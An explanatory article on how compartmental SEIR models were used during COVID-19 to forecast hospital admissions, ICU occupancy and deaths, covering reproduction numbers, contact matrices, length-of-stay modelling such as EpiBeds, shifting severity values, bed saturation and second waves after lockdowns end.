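# Forecasting hospital beds, intensive care and deaths in COVID-19: compartmental models and the timing of reopening

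## What the models had to predict, and how they work

A compartmental model divides a population into groups by disease state, such as susceptible, infectious or recovered, and sets the rates at which people move between them. Epidemiologists have built such models since the 1920s. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and hospitals used them to project how many patients would need a ward or intensive care unit (ICU) bed, how many people would die, and how those numbers would change if a lockdown ended a few weeks sooner or later.

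Italy had roughly 210,000 hospital beds and 5,000 ICU beds at the start of 2020. At the peak, on 3 and 4 April, COVID-19 patients filled 4,068 ICU beds and 29,010 ward beds, according to the civil protection figures in *Predicted Effects of Stopping COVID-19 Lockdown on Italian Hospital Demand*, by Bollon, Paganini and colleagues (2020). That is about four-fifths of the ICU beds Italy had before the pandemic, and people with strokes and heart attacks still needed beds. The peak came 25 days after the national lockdown of 9 March, so a hospital that waited for its ICU to fill before acting was reacting to infections from weeks earlier. By 17 April, the number of ICU patients had fallen by 31% from its peak, but the number of ward patients had fallen by only 11%.

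A planner in March 2020 therefore needed three numbers, and they behave differently enough that one cannot stand in for another.

Admissions are the number of patients who enter hospital or intensive care each day. Emergency departments need this figure to plan staffing. Government advisers watch it because it responds to a change in transmission sooner than bed counts do, though still slowly. *Report 9*, Imperial College London's modelling study of 16 March 2020 (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), put the lag between a new restriction and its effect on hospital case numbers at two to three weeks.

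Occupancy is the number of beds in use at a given moment, which depends on length of stay as well as on admissions. This is the number a hospital manager can run out of. Extracts from government papers that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published show what hung on it. On 18 March the chief executive of NHS England told ministers of plans to discharge an estimated 16,000 patients in 21 days, defer non-urgent surgery and retrain anaesthetists to run ventilators. On the same day SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, backed national school closures to keep intensive care within its capacity. A best guess is not enough for decisions like these. The IHME COVID-19 health service utilization forecasting team (2020), in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, observed that planners need the likeliest path and will also want to plan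 for the higher values in the range. (IHME is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington.)

Deaths mattered most to the people choosing between policies, since they are the harm a lockdown is meant to prevent. When tests were scarce, death counts were also more reliable than infection counts, so several groups worked backwards from deaths to estimate infections.

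### The SEIR equations

Most COVID-19 models adapt one template, the SEIR model. It has four compartments: S, the number of susceptible people; E, the number exposed, meaning infected but not yet infectious; I, the number infectious; and R, the number recovered and immune. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, writes the equations for shares of the population. In numbers of people, with N for the total population, they are:

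```
dS/dt = −β S I / N
dE/dt =  β S I / N − σ E
dI/dt =  σ E − γ I
dR/dt =  γ I
```

Each left-hand side is the change per day in one compartment. β S I / N is the number of new infections per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and the fraction S/N reduces this number as immunity builds up. People leave the exposed compartment at rate σ, so the mean latent period is 1/σ days. They leave the infectious compartment at rate γ, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days. Everyone who leaves one compartment enters the next, so the four always add up to N.

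To illustrate, suppose that 10,000 people are infectious in a country of 60 million where almost nobody is immune, and that the latent period is 3 days, the infectious period is 5 days and β = 0.52. Each day, those 10,000 people cause about 5,200 new infections and 2,000 of them recover, so the epidemic grows.

These four lines don't include hospital patients, so modellers add compartments for ward patients, ICU patients and deaths. A share of the infections enters these compartments after a delay.

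### R0, Rt and the growth rate

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no restrictions apply. In the SEIR model it is the daily rate of infecting others multiplied by the number of days spent infectious:

R0 = β/γ

With the illustrative numbers, R0 = 0.52 × 5 = 2.6.

Once some people are immune or have changed their behaviour, the relevant number is Rt, the average number of people one case infects at time t:

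Rt = R0 × c × s

Here s is the susceptible share, S/N, and c is the level of contact that can transmit the virus, as a fraction of its pre-pandemic level. Ma's lecture notes give the formula without c because they describe an epidemic without control measures. Infections rise when Rt is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. If R0 is 2.6 and nearly everyone is susceptible, contact has to drop below 1/2.6, or 38% of normal, before infections fall. In the first wave, Rt fell almost entirely because c fell. Bollon and colleagues assumed that fewer than 10% of Italians had had the virus by April 2020, which would leave s above 0.9.

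An Rt of 2 could mean that infections double every few days or every few years, depending on how long each infection takes to cause the next. The growth rate r measures this speed as the daily exponential rate at which infections rise or fall. When r is positive, infections double every ln(2)/r days. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) puts the doubling time in the UK before the March lockdown at three to four days, which makes r about 0.2 per day.

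The two quantities are easiest to connect in the SIR model, which leaves out the exposed compartment. Early on, when S is close to N, the equation for infectious people reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The growth rate is then β − γ. Substituting β = R0 × γ and writing T for the infectious period 1/γ gives

r = (R0 − 1)/T

and the same formula holds later with Rt in place of R0, as long as Rt changes slowly. The Royal Society gives the same expression but takes T to be the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In Ma's SIR model this makes no difference, because the generation time and the infectious period have the same distribution.

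Add a latent period and it does make a difference. The formula becomes an approximation, and a rough one. The exact relation for the SEIR model, which *Transmissibility of COVID-19 in 11 major cities in China* gives in a convenient form, is

R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period)

The size of the error is clearest when R0 is calculated from the observed British growth rate of 0.2 per day, again with a 3-day latent period and a 5-day infectious period.

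| Formula | R0 implied | Cut in transmission needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| r = (R0 − 1)/T, T = infectious period (5 days) | 2.0 | 50% |
| r = (R0 − 1)/T, T = mean generation time (8 days) | 2.6 | 62% |
| Exact SEIR relation | 3.2 | 69% |

All three rows fit the same epidemic curve but imply rather different lockdowns. This is one reason the Royal Society regards r as easier to measure than R, since r can be estimated directly from the counts, while R also needs an assumption about timing. In Britain, ten groups using different models and data sent their estimates to SPI-M, SAGE's modelling subgroup, whose members then agreed on a range. The Royal Society judged that the uncertainty intervals published for R up to August 2020 were too narrow.

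### Age groups, contact matrices and lockdown

The equations so far assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. That is a poor assumption for hospital planning, because schoolchildren mostly meet other schoolchildren, while older people fill most of the beds. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 1.2% of people with symptoms in their twenties would need hospital care, against 27.3% of those aged 80 and over. Modellers therefore give each age group its own S, E, I and R, and link the groups with a contact matrix, a table of the average number of people in each age group whom a person in a given group meets per day. The number of new infections in each group is then a sum over all the groups its members meet. The usual source for the table is POLYMOD, a survey of 7,290 people in eight European countries, which *Sample size in social contact surveys for epidemic modelling and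 risk prediction* describes as the most widely used survey of its kind. R0 is proportional to the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix multiplies infections from one generation to the next once the proportion in each age group has settled. The link between Rt and r also changes, and *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* derives a version of it that depends on who meets whom.

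Modellers represent a lockdown by multiplying β by a factor c below 1, because fewer contacts mean fewer chances to infect. They leave σ and γ unchanged, because staying at home does not change how long the infection lasts.

*Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* (Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) measured c directly for the British lockdown. The team surveyed 1,356 UK adults between 24 and 27 March, just after the stay-at-home order, and asked whom they had met the day before. Respondents averaged 2.8 contacts, compared with 10.8 in the British part of POLYMOD. The ratio of the two contact matrices' eigenvalues, which accounts for who had stopped meeting whom, was 0.24. Starting from an R0 of 2.6, the team estimated a reproduction number of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.89).

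In the illustrative country, c = 0.24 cuts β from 0.52 to about 0.125. New infections drop at once from 5,200 to about 1,250 a day, fewer than the 2,000 daily recoveries, and the number of infectious people starts to shrink once those already in the latent stage have become infectious. Infections fall more slowly than they grew. By the exact SEIR relation, they had been doubling every four and a half days, and at an Rt of 0.62 they take about 13 days to halve.

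The survey result depends on several assumptions. Jarvis and colleagues had no ethical approval to ask parents about their children's contacts, so they used children's contact data from the POLYMOD survey, with school contacts removed. People over 70 made up 7.8% of the sample but 17.3% of the adult population. The method also assumes that a contact during lockdown carries the same risk as one before it. If only skin-to-skin contact transmits the virus, the estimated reproduction number falls from 0.62 to 0.37. Still, every version of the estimate was below 1, and the survey made it available weeks before hospital data could have.

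Baseline contact rates also change over time. Mossong (2026), in *On the evolution of the company we keep*, reports that a post-pandemic British survey found 9.1 contacts a day, 20% fewer than in 2006. A modeller who compares c with the old POLYMOD figures today would mistake part of that long-run decline for caution about infection.

Full-scale models represent a lockdown by changing contact rates separately for each setting. In *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK*, Keeling, Hill and colleagues (2021) built an age-structured SEIR model with five-year age bands for each of ten UK regions. They scaled down the contact matrices for school, work and other activities and scaled up the household matrix, since people who stay at home see more of their families. But an ordinary SEIR model can produce a growing epidemic even with all transmission outside the home switched off, because it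 does not account for households running out of people to infect. Keeling and colleagues fixed this by tracking the first infection in each household separately and letting only that one infect the rest of the household.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, which anyone can score against the outcome, while a scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen under stated conditions. Modelers use the same equations for both, and newspaper reporters in 2020 seldom distinguished between them.

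Keeling and colleagues had data up to 21 April 2020 and forecast the next nine days, to 30 April, with the lockdown still in place. Their forecasts could be checked against the bed counts and deaths that hospitals later recorded. Bollon and colleagues instead produced scenario projections of Italian bed demand up to September under two hypothetical timetables for easing the lockdown. If the government followed neither timetable, a mismatch with the real bed counts would not be evidence against the model, so testing such a projection requires first checking whether its conditions came true.

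Some statements fall between forecasts and conditional projections. In March 2020 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine warned in *Critical care beds in the UK and differences in reporting* that the UK could reach or exceed its critical care capacity by the end of the month if transmission did not fall in the coming days. The warning was conditional, but a change in behaviour takes two to three weeks to affect hospitals, so most of the patients who would need those beds by 31 March already had the virus. A fall in transmission could do little to change demand by then, though it would almost entirely determine demand over three months. It therefore seems fair to score this warning as a forecast.

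### Two famous projections of other kinds

Neither of the two best-known projections of March 2020 came from a compartmental model.

*Report 9* simulated individuals, using a program that Ferguson and colleagues adapted from one written for pandemic influenza. The program creates a virtual population of Great Britain and uses census data to assign people to households, schools and workplaces. The virus spreads between people in those places and through random encounters in the community. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. The report's methods section describes these simulated meetings, whose overall pattern matches the contact surveys, although Mossong describes the study as built on contact matrices. This kind of program can directly represent a policy such as "the whole household stays in for 14 days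 if one member has symptoms", whereas compartmental modellers need a workaround.

The model used by Ferguson and colleagues still follows the same underlying logic as the SEIR equations, and many of the results are similar. With an R0 of 2.4 and no response to the epidemic, Ferguson and colleagues projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus. The plain SEIR equations with the same R0 give 88%. Including realistic households and workplaces lowers the total somewhat, but most of the population is still infected.

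The report's most famous figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, is a projection for that scenario of no response, which the report itself calls "unlikely". People have often quoted the figure since as a failed forecast. The same scenario gave 2.2 million deaths in the United States and a peak demand for ICU beds more than 30 times the supply. For the same R0, projected British deaths over two years ranged from 8,700 to 510,000, depending on which measures the government took and how early it triggered them. The finding most relevant to policy was that isolating cases, quarantining their households and shielding the over-70s would halve deaths but still leave peak demand for intensive care at eight times the surge capacity, then about 5,000 beds. A government dashboard of 15 March, the day before Imperial published the report, has the same two figures and is among the papers of the UK Covid-19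 Inquiry (2023).

IHME's first model, released later that month and intended for hospital administrators and local, state and federal policymakers, fitted a curve to deaths and did not simulate transmission. IHME assumed that cumulative deaths in each place follow an S-shaped curve, the Gaussian error function, with three adjustable features: the final height, the date of the steepest rise and the steepness. For places early in their epidemics, it also drew on data from places further along, above all Wuhan, the only one whose curve had already flattened. It then estimated hospital demand from deaths, using the ratio of admissions to deaths at each age and typical lengths of stay. The central estimate for the United States was 81,114 deaths over four months, with a range from 38,242 to 162,106.

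There were good reasons to fit a curve to deaths in March 2020. Death counts were the best data available, and a curve fit needs no guess about R0, the latent period or the number of undetected infections. But if cumulative deaths follow the error function, daily deaths follow a bell curve, which falls as fast as it rises. The SEIR equations don't require this symmetry. In the illustrative country, infections doubled in four and a half days on the way up and took 13 days to halve on the way down, because the rise depends on R0 and the fall depends on how far people cut their contacts. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University also noted, in NCRC's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, that the approach limits the model's ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

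For anyone considering reopening, the larger gap was that the IHME model could not predict a resurgence. The IHME team assumed that every state would have its distancing measures in place within a week and would keep them. Their curve did not track how many people were still susceptible and had no level of contact that could be raised again, so users could not enter a reopening date and see what followed.

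## From infections to hospital beds, intensive care and deaths

The IHME team started from deaths and worked back to beds. The clinical part of a compartmental model works in the other direction, calculating patients and deaths from the daily infections produced by the SEIR equations. Most modellers assume that people in hospital no longer infect anyone outside it, so the clinical part does not affect the number of infections. An incorrect length of stay therefore does not change the epidemic curve, but it can still put the bed forecast off by half.

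### The route through the hospital

In *EpiBeds*, Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2022) describe a model simple enough to follow step by step. They built it during the pandemic and sent the National Health Service weekly forecasts for all four UK nations.

The calculation begins with the share of infections that lead to admission. Overton and colleagues assumed that 55% of infected people never develop symptoms and that 8% of those who do will need a hospital bed, so 3.6% of all infections lead to admission. This is an average over all ages, and the share is far higher among older people, as in Ferguson and colleagues' figures.

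Hospital admissions lag infections by about ten days, because symptoms begin 4.85 days after infection on average and admission follows 5.2 days later. A hundred admissions a day correspond to roughly 2,800 infections a day ten days earlier. Before the British lockdown of March 2020, infections were doubling every three to four days, so daily infections would have grown about sevenfold between a patient's infection and admission.

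Leclerc, Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences*, traced the sequence of beds for about 36,500 hospital patients and found that 82% used only a ward bed. The most common other route was from a ward to critical care and back to a ward. In EpiBeds, patients who need intensive care enter it 2.8 days after admission, and all who survive it move to a ward, where first-wave patients spent another 12 days on average. These moves may help explain why Italian ward occupancy fell much more slowly than ICU occupancy in April 2020, since patients leaving intensive care still needed ward beds.

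Patients leave the model when they are discharged or die, and they can die on the ward or in intensive care. With the first-wave averages, deaths on the ward occur about 19 days after infection, and deaths in intensive care about 25 days after.

### Counting occupied beds

A patient who arrived five days ago needs a bed today only if she is still there. Occupancy is therefore the sum of all past admissions, with each day's intake weighted by the share of patients who have not yet left:

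```
B(t) = A(t) S(0) + A(t−1) S(1) + A(t−2) S(2) + …
```

Here A(t−a) is the number of patients admitted a days ago, and S(a) is the probability that a stay lasts longer than a days. *Evaluating the strategies to control SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant spread in New Caledonia* uses this sum almost unchanged to calculate ICU occupancy. A hospital with good records can estimate S(a) directly. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* (Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2021) does this for several Dutch hospitals with the Kaplan–Meier method, which also uses data from patients whose stays have not ended. A patient on day nine, for example, counts as a stay of at least nine days.

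Suppose a region's hospitals admit 100 COVID-19 patients a day, 12% of them go to intensive care, and the mean ICU stay is 12 days. If admissions hold steady, the region needs 12 patients a day × 12 days = 144 ICU beds. Only the mean stay matters in this case, because the values of S(a) add up to the mean whatever the distribution of stays.

Admissions in an epidemic seldom hold steady. The simplest way to deal with this is to assume exponential stays, which means that the same fraction of patients, 1/L, leaves each day, where L is the mean stay. Occupancy then changes by the difference between arrivals and departures:

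```
dB/dt = A − B/L
```

If admissions have been growing at rate r for several weeks, occupancy grows at that rate too, so dB/dt equals rB. Substituting this and rearranging gives

B = A / (r + 1/L)

If admissions are doubling every 14 days (r = +0.05), the 12 daily ICU admissions correspond to 12/(0.05 + 0.083) = 90 occupied beds. If admissions are halving every 21 days (r = −0.033), the same 12 admissions correspond to 12/(−0.033 + 0.083) = 240 beds. The totals differ because some patients have been in intensive care for three weeks, and they were admitted when daily admissions were lower than now if the epidemic is growing, or higher if it is shrinking.

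A manager who looks only at current bed counts can badly underestimate how many beds will be needed. In the growing epidemic, 90 beds are in use when there are 12 admissions a day. If admissions stayed at 12 a day from then on, occupancy would still rise to 144. The formula stops applying when admissions fall by more than 1/L a day, about 8% here, because occupancy then falls more slowly than admissions, at the rate patients leave.

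The same arithmetic explains why occupancy peaks after admissions do. Beds keep filling for as long as more patients arrive than leave. On the day admissions peak, most of the patients going home or dying belong to earlier, smaller intakes, so occupancy goes on rising until departures catch up. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, a paper on the mathematics of queues, shows that when arrivals trace a parabola, the number of occupied places equals arrivals times mean stay apart from a time lag and a shift in level. Working out the lag from the occupancy sum gives

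lag = (L/2) × (1 + variance of stay / L²)

If hospital stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of L = 12 days, their variance is L², so occupancy peaks 12 days after admissions. The lag would be 6 days if every patient stayed exactly 12 days.

### Why one exponential stage is often too crude

In a model with a constant exit rate, a patient admitted this morning is as likely to leave tomorrow as one admitted a month ago. Many simulated patients therefore leave almost at once, and a few stay for a very long time. Diallo, Ezzinbi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, point out that with a mean hospital stay of 11.8 days, a single exponential stage discharges about 22% of patients within three days, which they regard as clinically unrealistic.

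The usual remedy is to split the compartment into n stages in sequence, each lasting L/n days on average:

```
dB1/dt = A          − (n/L) B1
dB2/dt = (n/L) B1   − (n/L) B2
...
dBn/dt = (n/L) Bn−1 − (n/L) Bn
```

Occupancy is the sum of B1 to Bn. The time in each stage is still exponentially distributed, but patients must pass through every stage before leaving, so very short stays become rare. Very long stays also become rare, because a patient would have to be slow in every stage. The total stay follows an Erlang distribution with mean L and variance L²/n. For the 11.8-day stay, two stages reduce the share of patients who leave within three days to about 9%, and three stages reduce it to about 4% (Diallo and colleagues report 8% and 3%). A modeller who knows the mean and standard deviation of real stays can set n to the whole number nearest (mean/standard deviation)².

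The choice changes the answer to the worked example, even though the mean stay is 12 days in every row:

| Stages | Standard deviation of stay | ICU beds, r = +0.05 | ICU beds, steady | ICU beds, r = −0.033 | Lag of occupancy peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 12 days | 90 | 144 | 240 | 12 days |
| 3 | 7 days | 101 | 144 | 193 | 8 days |
| Every stay identical | 0 | 108 | 144 | 177 | 6 days |

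A model with one stage where three are right will underestimate beds during growth and then overestimate them during the decline.

However, real intensive care stays often look exponential. *Tackling the Waves of COVID-19*, a study of five hospitals near Munich, reports a mean ward stay of 10.3 days with a standard deviation of 7.4, which is consistent with two stages. Its ICU stays averaged 13.8 days with a standard deviation of 14.8, which is consistent with a single stage, or an exponential distribution. *Balancing scarce hospital resources during the COVID-19 pandemic using discrete-event simulation* found a similar pattern. ICU stays averaged 18.4 days with a standard deviation of 17.9, while a two-stage Erlang distribution fitted the ward stay after intensive care. Diallo and colleagues use two stages for both wards and ICUs, but these figures don't support two stages for ICUs. ICU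 patients are probably too varied for two stages to fit, since some leave after two days and others spend weeks on a ventilator.

For the time before admission, Overton and colleagues used three stages from infection to symptoms and two from symptoms to hospital. Plötzke, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Linear Chain Trick in epidemiological models*, compared single stages with chains of several stages by suddenly halving or doubling contacts in otherwise identical models. After the initial jump, infections started drifting up or down immediately in the single-stage models, while in the models with chains they changed after a lag, and more steeply. Over 40 days, the models with chains had up to 70% fewer daily infections than the single-stage models after the halving and up to 40% more after the doubling. Adding stages brought the epidemic peak forward at a reproduction number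 of 2 and delayed it at 4, but didn't change the total number of people infected.

### EpiBeds in England

Inside the hospital, Overton and colleagues used single stages, because the standard deviation of each length of stay was close to its mean, as it is in an exponential distribution. They also sorted patients by what would eventually happen to them, because stays differed considerably with the outcome. An ordinary ward compartment with several exits imposes the same average stay on everybody, whichever exit they take. But first-wave patients bound for intensive care left the ward after 2.8 days, and patients who recovered without it left after 9.4. EpiBeds therefore has three ward compartments, for patients who will recover (HR), enter intensive care (HC) or die on the ward (HD). It has two ICU compartments, for patients who will step down (CM) or die (CD), and one for patients who have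 stepped down (MR). With A admissions a day and the first-wave stays, the equations are:

```
dHR/dt = (1 − pC − pT) A    − HR/9.37
dHC/dt = pC A               − HC/2.79
dHD/dt = pT A               − HD/8.93
dCM/dt = (1 − pD) HC/2.79   − CM/15.93
dCD/dt = pD HC/2.79         − CD/11.84
dMR/dt = CM/15.93           − MR/11.85
deaths per day = HD/8.93 + CD/11.84
```

The three probabilities are the share of admitted patients who enter intensive care (pC), the share of admitted patients who die without entering it (pT) and the share of ICU patients who die (pD). ICU occupancy is the sum of CM and CD, and hospital occupancy is the sum of all six compartments.

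In the preprint of *EpiBeds*, Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2021) took lengths of stay from a national surveillance system that recorded the dates on which individual patients entered and left each unit. They could not use it to count patients, because hospitals chose whom to report and some reported only critical care cases. Instead, they took admissions, total beds and ICU beds from daily NHS situation reports, and deaths from a list of all deaths in English hospitals among patients with a positive test. They then adjusted the transmission rate and the three probabilities until the model matched all four series. The three probabilities are barely identifiable from these series alone, because the route patients took cannot be determined from a count of deaths. The team therefore tied pD closely to the patient records, which covered about 90% of ICU patients.

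| | First wave (to mid-September 2020) | Second wave (August to December 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions who enter ICU | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| ICU patients who die | 34% | 30% |
| Admissions who die without entering ICU | 32% | 23% |
| Mean ICU stay, survivors | 15.9 days | 8.6 days |
| Mean ICU stay, patients who die | 11.8 days | 15.3 days |
| Mean ward stay after ICU | 11.9 days | 6.5 days |
| Mean stay without ICU, survivors | 9.4 days | 10.0 days |
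| Mean stay without ICU, patients who die | 8.9 days | 12.2 days |

About one patient in eight went to intensive care in both waves (the preprint rounds this to 12%, the published paper to 13%). Almost everything else changed. Putting each column into the equations with a steady 100 admissions a day shows how much:

- ICU beds fall from 182 to 134.
- Ward beds rise from 938 to 1,017.
- Deaths fall from 36 to 27 a day.

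A hospital that planned for the second wave with first-wave numbers would have prepared about a third too many ICU beds and slightly too few ward beds.

The fall in deaths outside intensive care is probably a little overstated. For the first wave, the team counted only patients who tested positive after admission, because including those who had tested positive beforehand made the four series harder to reconcile. This left fewer admissions in the denominator, which made the share of first-wave patients who died look higher. The direction of the change is not in doubt, because separate patient records also show a steep fall in hospital mortality over the same months.

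Overton and colleagues tested the model's forecasts by rerunning it for the 1st and 15th of each month from April 2020, using the data available at the time. Over the two weeks after each date, 77% of observations fell inside the 90% prediction intervals, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow. The 1 December forecast was the least accurate. It was based on transmission continuing unchanged, but the second national lockdown ended the next day and the Alpha variant was spreading.

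### Why most deaths happened outside intensive care

Of every 100 patients admitted in the first wave, about 12 entered intensive care and 4 died there. Another 32 died without ever entering it. By these estimates, 88% of hospital deaths in the first wave and 86% in the second happened outside the ICU. (The paper's own text has 89% and 84%, which does not quite match its table.)

These were mostly frail people for whom intensive care was unsuitable, according to Overton and colleagues. Doctors therefore sent the ICU seriously ill, often younger patients who had a fair chance of surviving the treatment, rather than simply those most likely to die. About 36% of first-wave patients who never entered intensive care died, slightly more than the 34% death rate in intensive care.

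This makes ICU demand a poor guide to deaths. In Plötzke and colleagues' model, patients die only in intensive care, so deaths are a delayed fraction of ICU admissions. This model could not reproduce the English first wave, which had 36 deaths for every 12 or 13 ICU patients. *From individual-based epidemic models to McKendrick-von Foerster PDEs* (2020) describes the same problem with French data. Its model could match both bed counts and deaths only if some patients died without entering intensive care. In the revised model, about a quarter of all deaths came shortly after admission, and the fit still suggested that more patients were dying on the wards later in their stay.

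The share of hospital patients who enter intensive care and the share who die can move in opposite directions. In early September 2020, English admissions were concentrated among younger adults, and ICU admissions rose faster than the EpiBeds model could reproduce. As infections then spread to older people, the share entering intensive care fell and the share dying rose. Estimating deaths from ICU occupancy would therefore have given figures that were too high in September and too low in October.

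### How severity values went out of date

Modellers in spring 2020 had little choice but to use fixed severity values from the first published patients. In *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction*, Kirwan, Charlett and colleagues (2022) followed 259,727 hospital patients and estimated how the most important of these values, the risk of dying in hospital, changed. It fell from 40.3% for patients admitted in March 2020 to 8.1% for those admitted in June 2021. For every 100 patients admitted in June 2021, a model still using the March 2020 value would predict about 40 deaths instead of 8.

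Treatment improved, notably after the RECOVERY trial showed in June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Over the same period, patients became younger, then older again. Vaccination later lowered the risk of death for people who were still hospitalised. Kirwan and colleagues estimated that their hazard of death was 0.71 times the unvaccinated level after one dose and 0.56 times after two.

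Thresholds for admission also changed. Leclerc and colleagues note that English hospitals admitted everyone known to be infected until 11 March 2020, and from then on only those who needed admission. An estimate from February of the share of cases admitted would therefore have reflected infection control policy more than illness. Danish doctors sent 13% of COVID-19 patients to intensive care in the first wave and 8% afterwards, according to *Changes over time in characteristics, resource use and outcomes among ICU patients with COVID-19*. Among the ICU patients, use of invasive ventilation fell from 81% to 58% and the median ICU stay fell from 13 to 10 days, but mortality hardly changed.

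In Chile, ICU stays lengthened even as doctors gained experience with the disease. Goic, Bozanic-Leal and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19: Short-term forecast of ICU beds in times of crisis*, quote the head of the Chilean intensive care society as saying that stays had risen from 10 or 11 days to between 14 and 16 because doctors were intubating fewer patients and choosing more serious cases. The virus also changed. *Infection with SARS-CoV-2 variant Gamma (P.1) in Chile increased ICU admission risk* estimates that this variant raised the risk of needing intensive care three- to five-fold, with no detectable change in how long patients stayed there. A modeller who updated the length of stay but not the share of cases needing intensive care would have missed this increase.

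Some apparent changes in length of stay and ICU mortality came from incomplete records. At the end of March 2020, data that began on 1 March could not include a stay longer than 31 days. Overton and colleagues corrected for the missing long stays, but their estimates of length of stay still rose slowly until May as more patients completed their stays. Their early estimates of ICU mortality were much too high because patients who died left intensive care sooner than survivors did, so the first completed records included a disproportionate share of deaths.

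Severity values from one place also fitted other places poorly. Leclerc and colleagues modelled bed use in England from real admissions and lengths of stay taken from a national patient study. They predicted a peak of 4,530 critical care beds, 57% above the 2,881 in use on 12 April 2020, and overestimated the ward peak by 27%. The critical care stays that best reproduced each region's bed counts ranged from 8.1 days in the South East to 12.6 in London. They had also rounded every stay up to a whole day, which must account for some of the overestimate.

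Differing definitions also made the comparison harder. The national patient study counted high-dependency beds, a step below full intensive care, as critical care, and 17.9% of its patients used one or the other, compared with 12.5% in EpiBeds. In *Trends in 28-Day Mortality of Critical Care Patients With Coronavirus Disease 2019*, 32.9% of British ICU patients died within 28 days of admission, compared with 19.7% of high-dependency patients. A modeller who combines an admission share that includes high-dependency patients with a death rate for ICU patients alone, or the reverse, will get the wrong number of deaths even if both figures are correct.

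### When the beds run out

All of these calculations give demand, the number of beds patients would occupy if beds never ran out. Leclerc and colleagues set no maximum number of beds. Capistran, Capella and Christen (2021), in *Forecasting hospital demand in metropolitan areas during the current COVID-19 pandemic*, state that their Mexican model neglects saturation. Baas and colleagues treat the ward and the ICU as queues with unlimited places. Ignoring capacity is reasonable when the purpose is to decide how many beds to open, but the results no longer describe what happens in the hospital once the unit is full.

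A unit with C beds and a mean stay of L days can take only C/L new patients a day. If the region in the worked example has 120 ICU beds, it can admit 10 patients a day while 12 need a place. Demand rises towards 144 beds, but occupancy stays at 120. Each day two patients stay on a ward, move to another hospital or go without, and a death rate estimated among people who received intensive care does not apply to them. A modeller can cap the flow into the ICU at the number of beds that come free and give the overflow its own, higher death rate, though that rate is hard to estimate before an overflow happens.

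Doctors change their decisions well before every bed is full. In mid-May 2020, when ICUs in Santiago were more than 95% full, Goic and colleagues warned that hospitals under such pressure adjust their criteria for releasing patients from intensive care, so the length of stay depends on occupancy and is no longer a fixed input. Hospitals also add capacity, for instance by converting children's rooms for adults or adapting anaesthetic machines as ventilators. Care can also suffer without hospitals collapsing. *The Impact of Healthcare Pressures on the COVID-19 Hospitalisation Fatality Risk* (Mellor, Jones and Ward, 2024) found a small association between staff absence and deaths among English COVID-19 patients in 2022 and 2023 (odds ratio 1.04), but the study was observational and cannot establish that the absences caused the deaths.

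A full ICU also distorts the next forecast. When occupancy levels off because no beds are left, the curve looks the same as it would if infections had stopped growing. A modeller who fits a model with no limit on beds to those counts will wrongly infer that transmission has slowed or that fewer patients need intensive care.

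## Why lifting a lockdown can cause a second wave

A lockdown lowers c, the level of contact that can transmit the virus, but leaves most people susceptible. When the restrictions end and c rises, the virus meets a population almost as open to infection as it was at the start. Whether infections then grow depends on the formula from the SEIR model:

Rt = R0 × c × s

Suppose that R0 is 3 and that 93% of people are still susceptible, which is roughly the share in the UK after its first wave. Keeling and colleagues give 41,265 deaths by 1 August 2020. If 0.9% of infections are fatal, the average that Ferguson and colleagues used, about 4.6 million people had caught the virus, or 7% of the population. Infections then fall only while contact, c, is below 1/(3 × 0.93), or about 36% of normal. If contact rises to 60% of normal, Rt is 3 × 0.6 × 0.93 = 1.67 and a second wave begins.

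The table shows SEIR results for several contact levels, again with a 3-day latent period and a 5-day infectious period. In these calculations, everyone mixes evenly and contact stays at the new level permanently.

| Contact level c | Rt at reopening | Doubling time | Share ever infected when the wave peaks | Share ever infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.12 | 49 days | 17% | 26% |
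| 0.6 | 1.67 | 9 days | 44% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 2.23 | 6 days | 58% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 4 days | 67% | 93% |

An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 shortens the doubling time from seven weeks to nine days. A government doesn't know in advance which of these two levels will follow when it reopens shops and offices, so a modeller can easily forecast the second wave for the wrong season.

The susceptible share, s, matters just as much. At a contact level of 0.6, Rt would be 1.35 if 25% of people were immune instead of 7%, and 0.99 if 45% were immune. Because 0.99 is below 1, the same reopening would not cause a wave in that last case. Much of the disagreement in April 2020 over whether to expect a second wave was about s, which nobody had yet measured well.

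Because the formula multiplies c by s, a modeller can also represent a lockdown by reducing the number of people available to infect. Mugisha, Ssebuliba and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mathematical modeling of COVID-19 transmission dynamics in Uganda* because Uganda enforced its lockdown strictly. In the model, demand for hospital beds peaked at 844 within a year if 30% of the population could mix, but passed 15,000 if 50% could. Uganda had 3,200 beds. The paper's formula and parameter values give a reproduction number of about 0.6 in the first case and just over 1 in the second. This explains the jump, because when the number is below 1, only infected travellers keep the epidemic going.

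### Nine months of lockdown, then none

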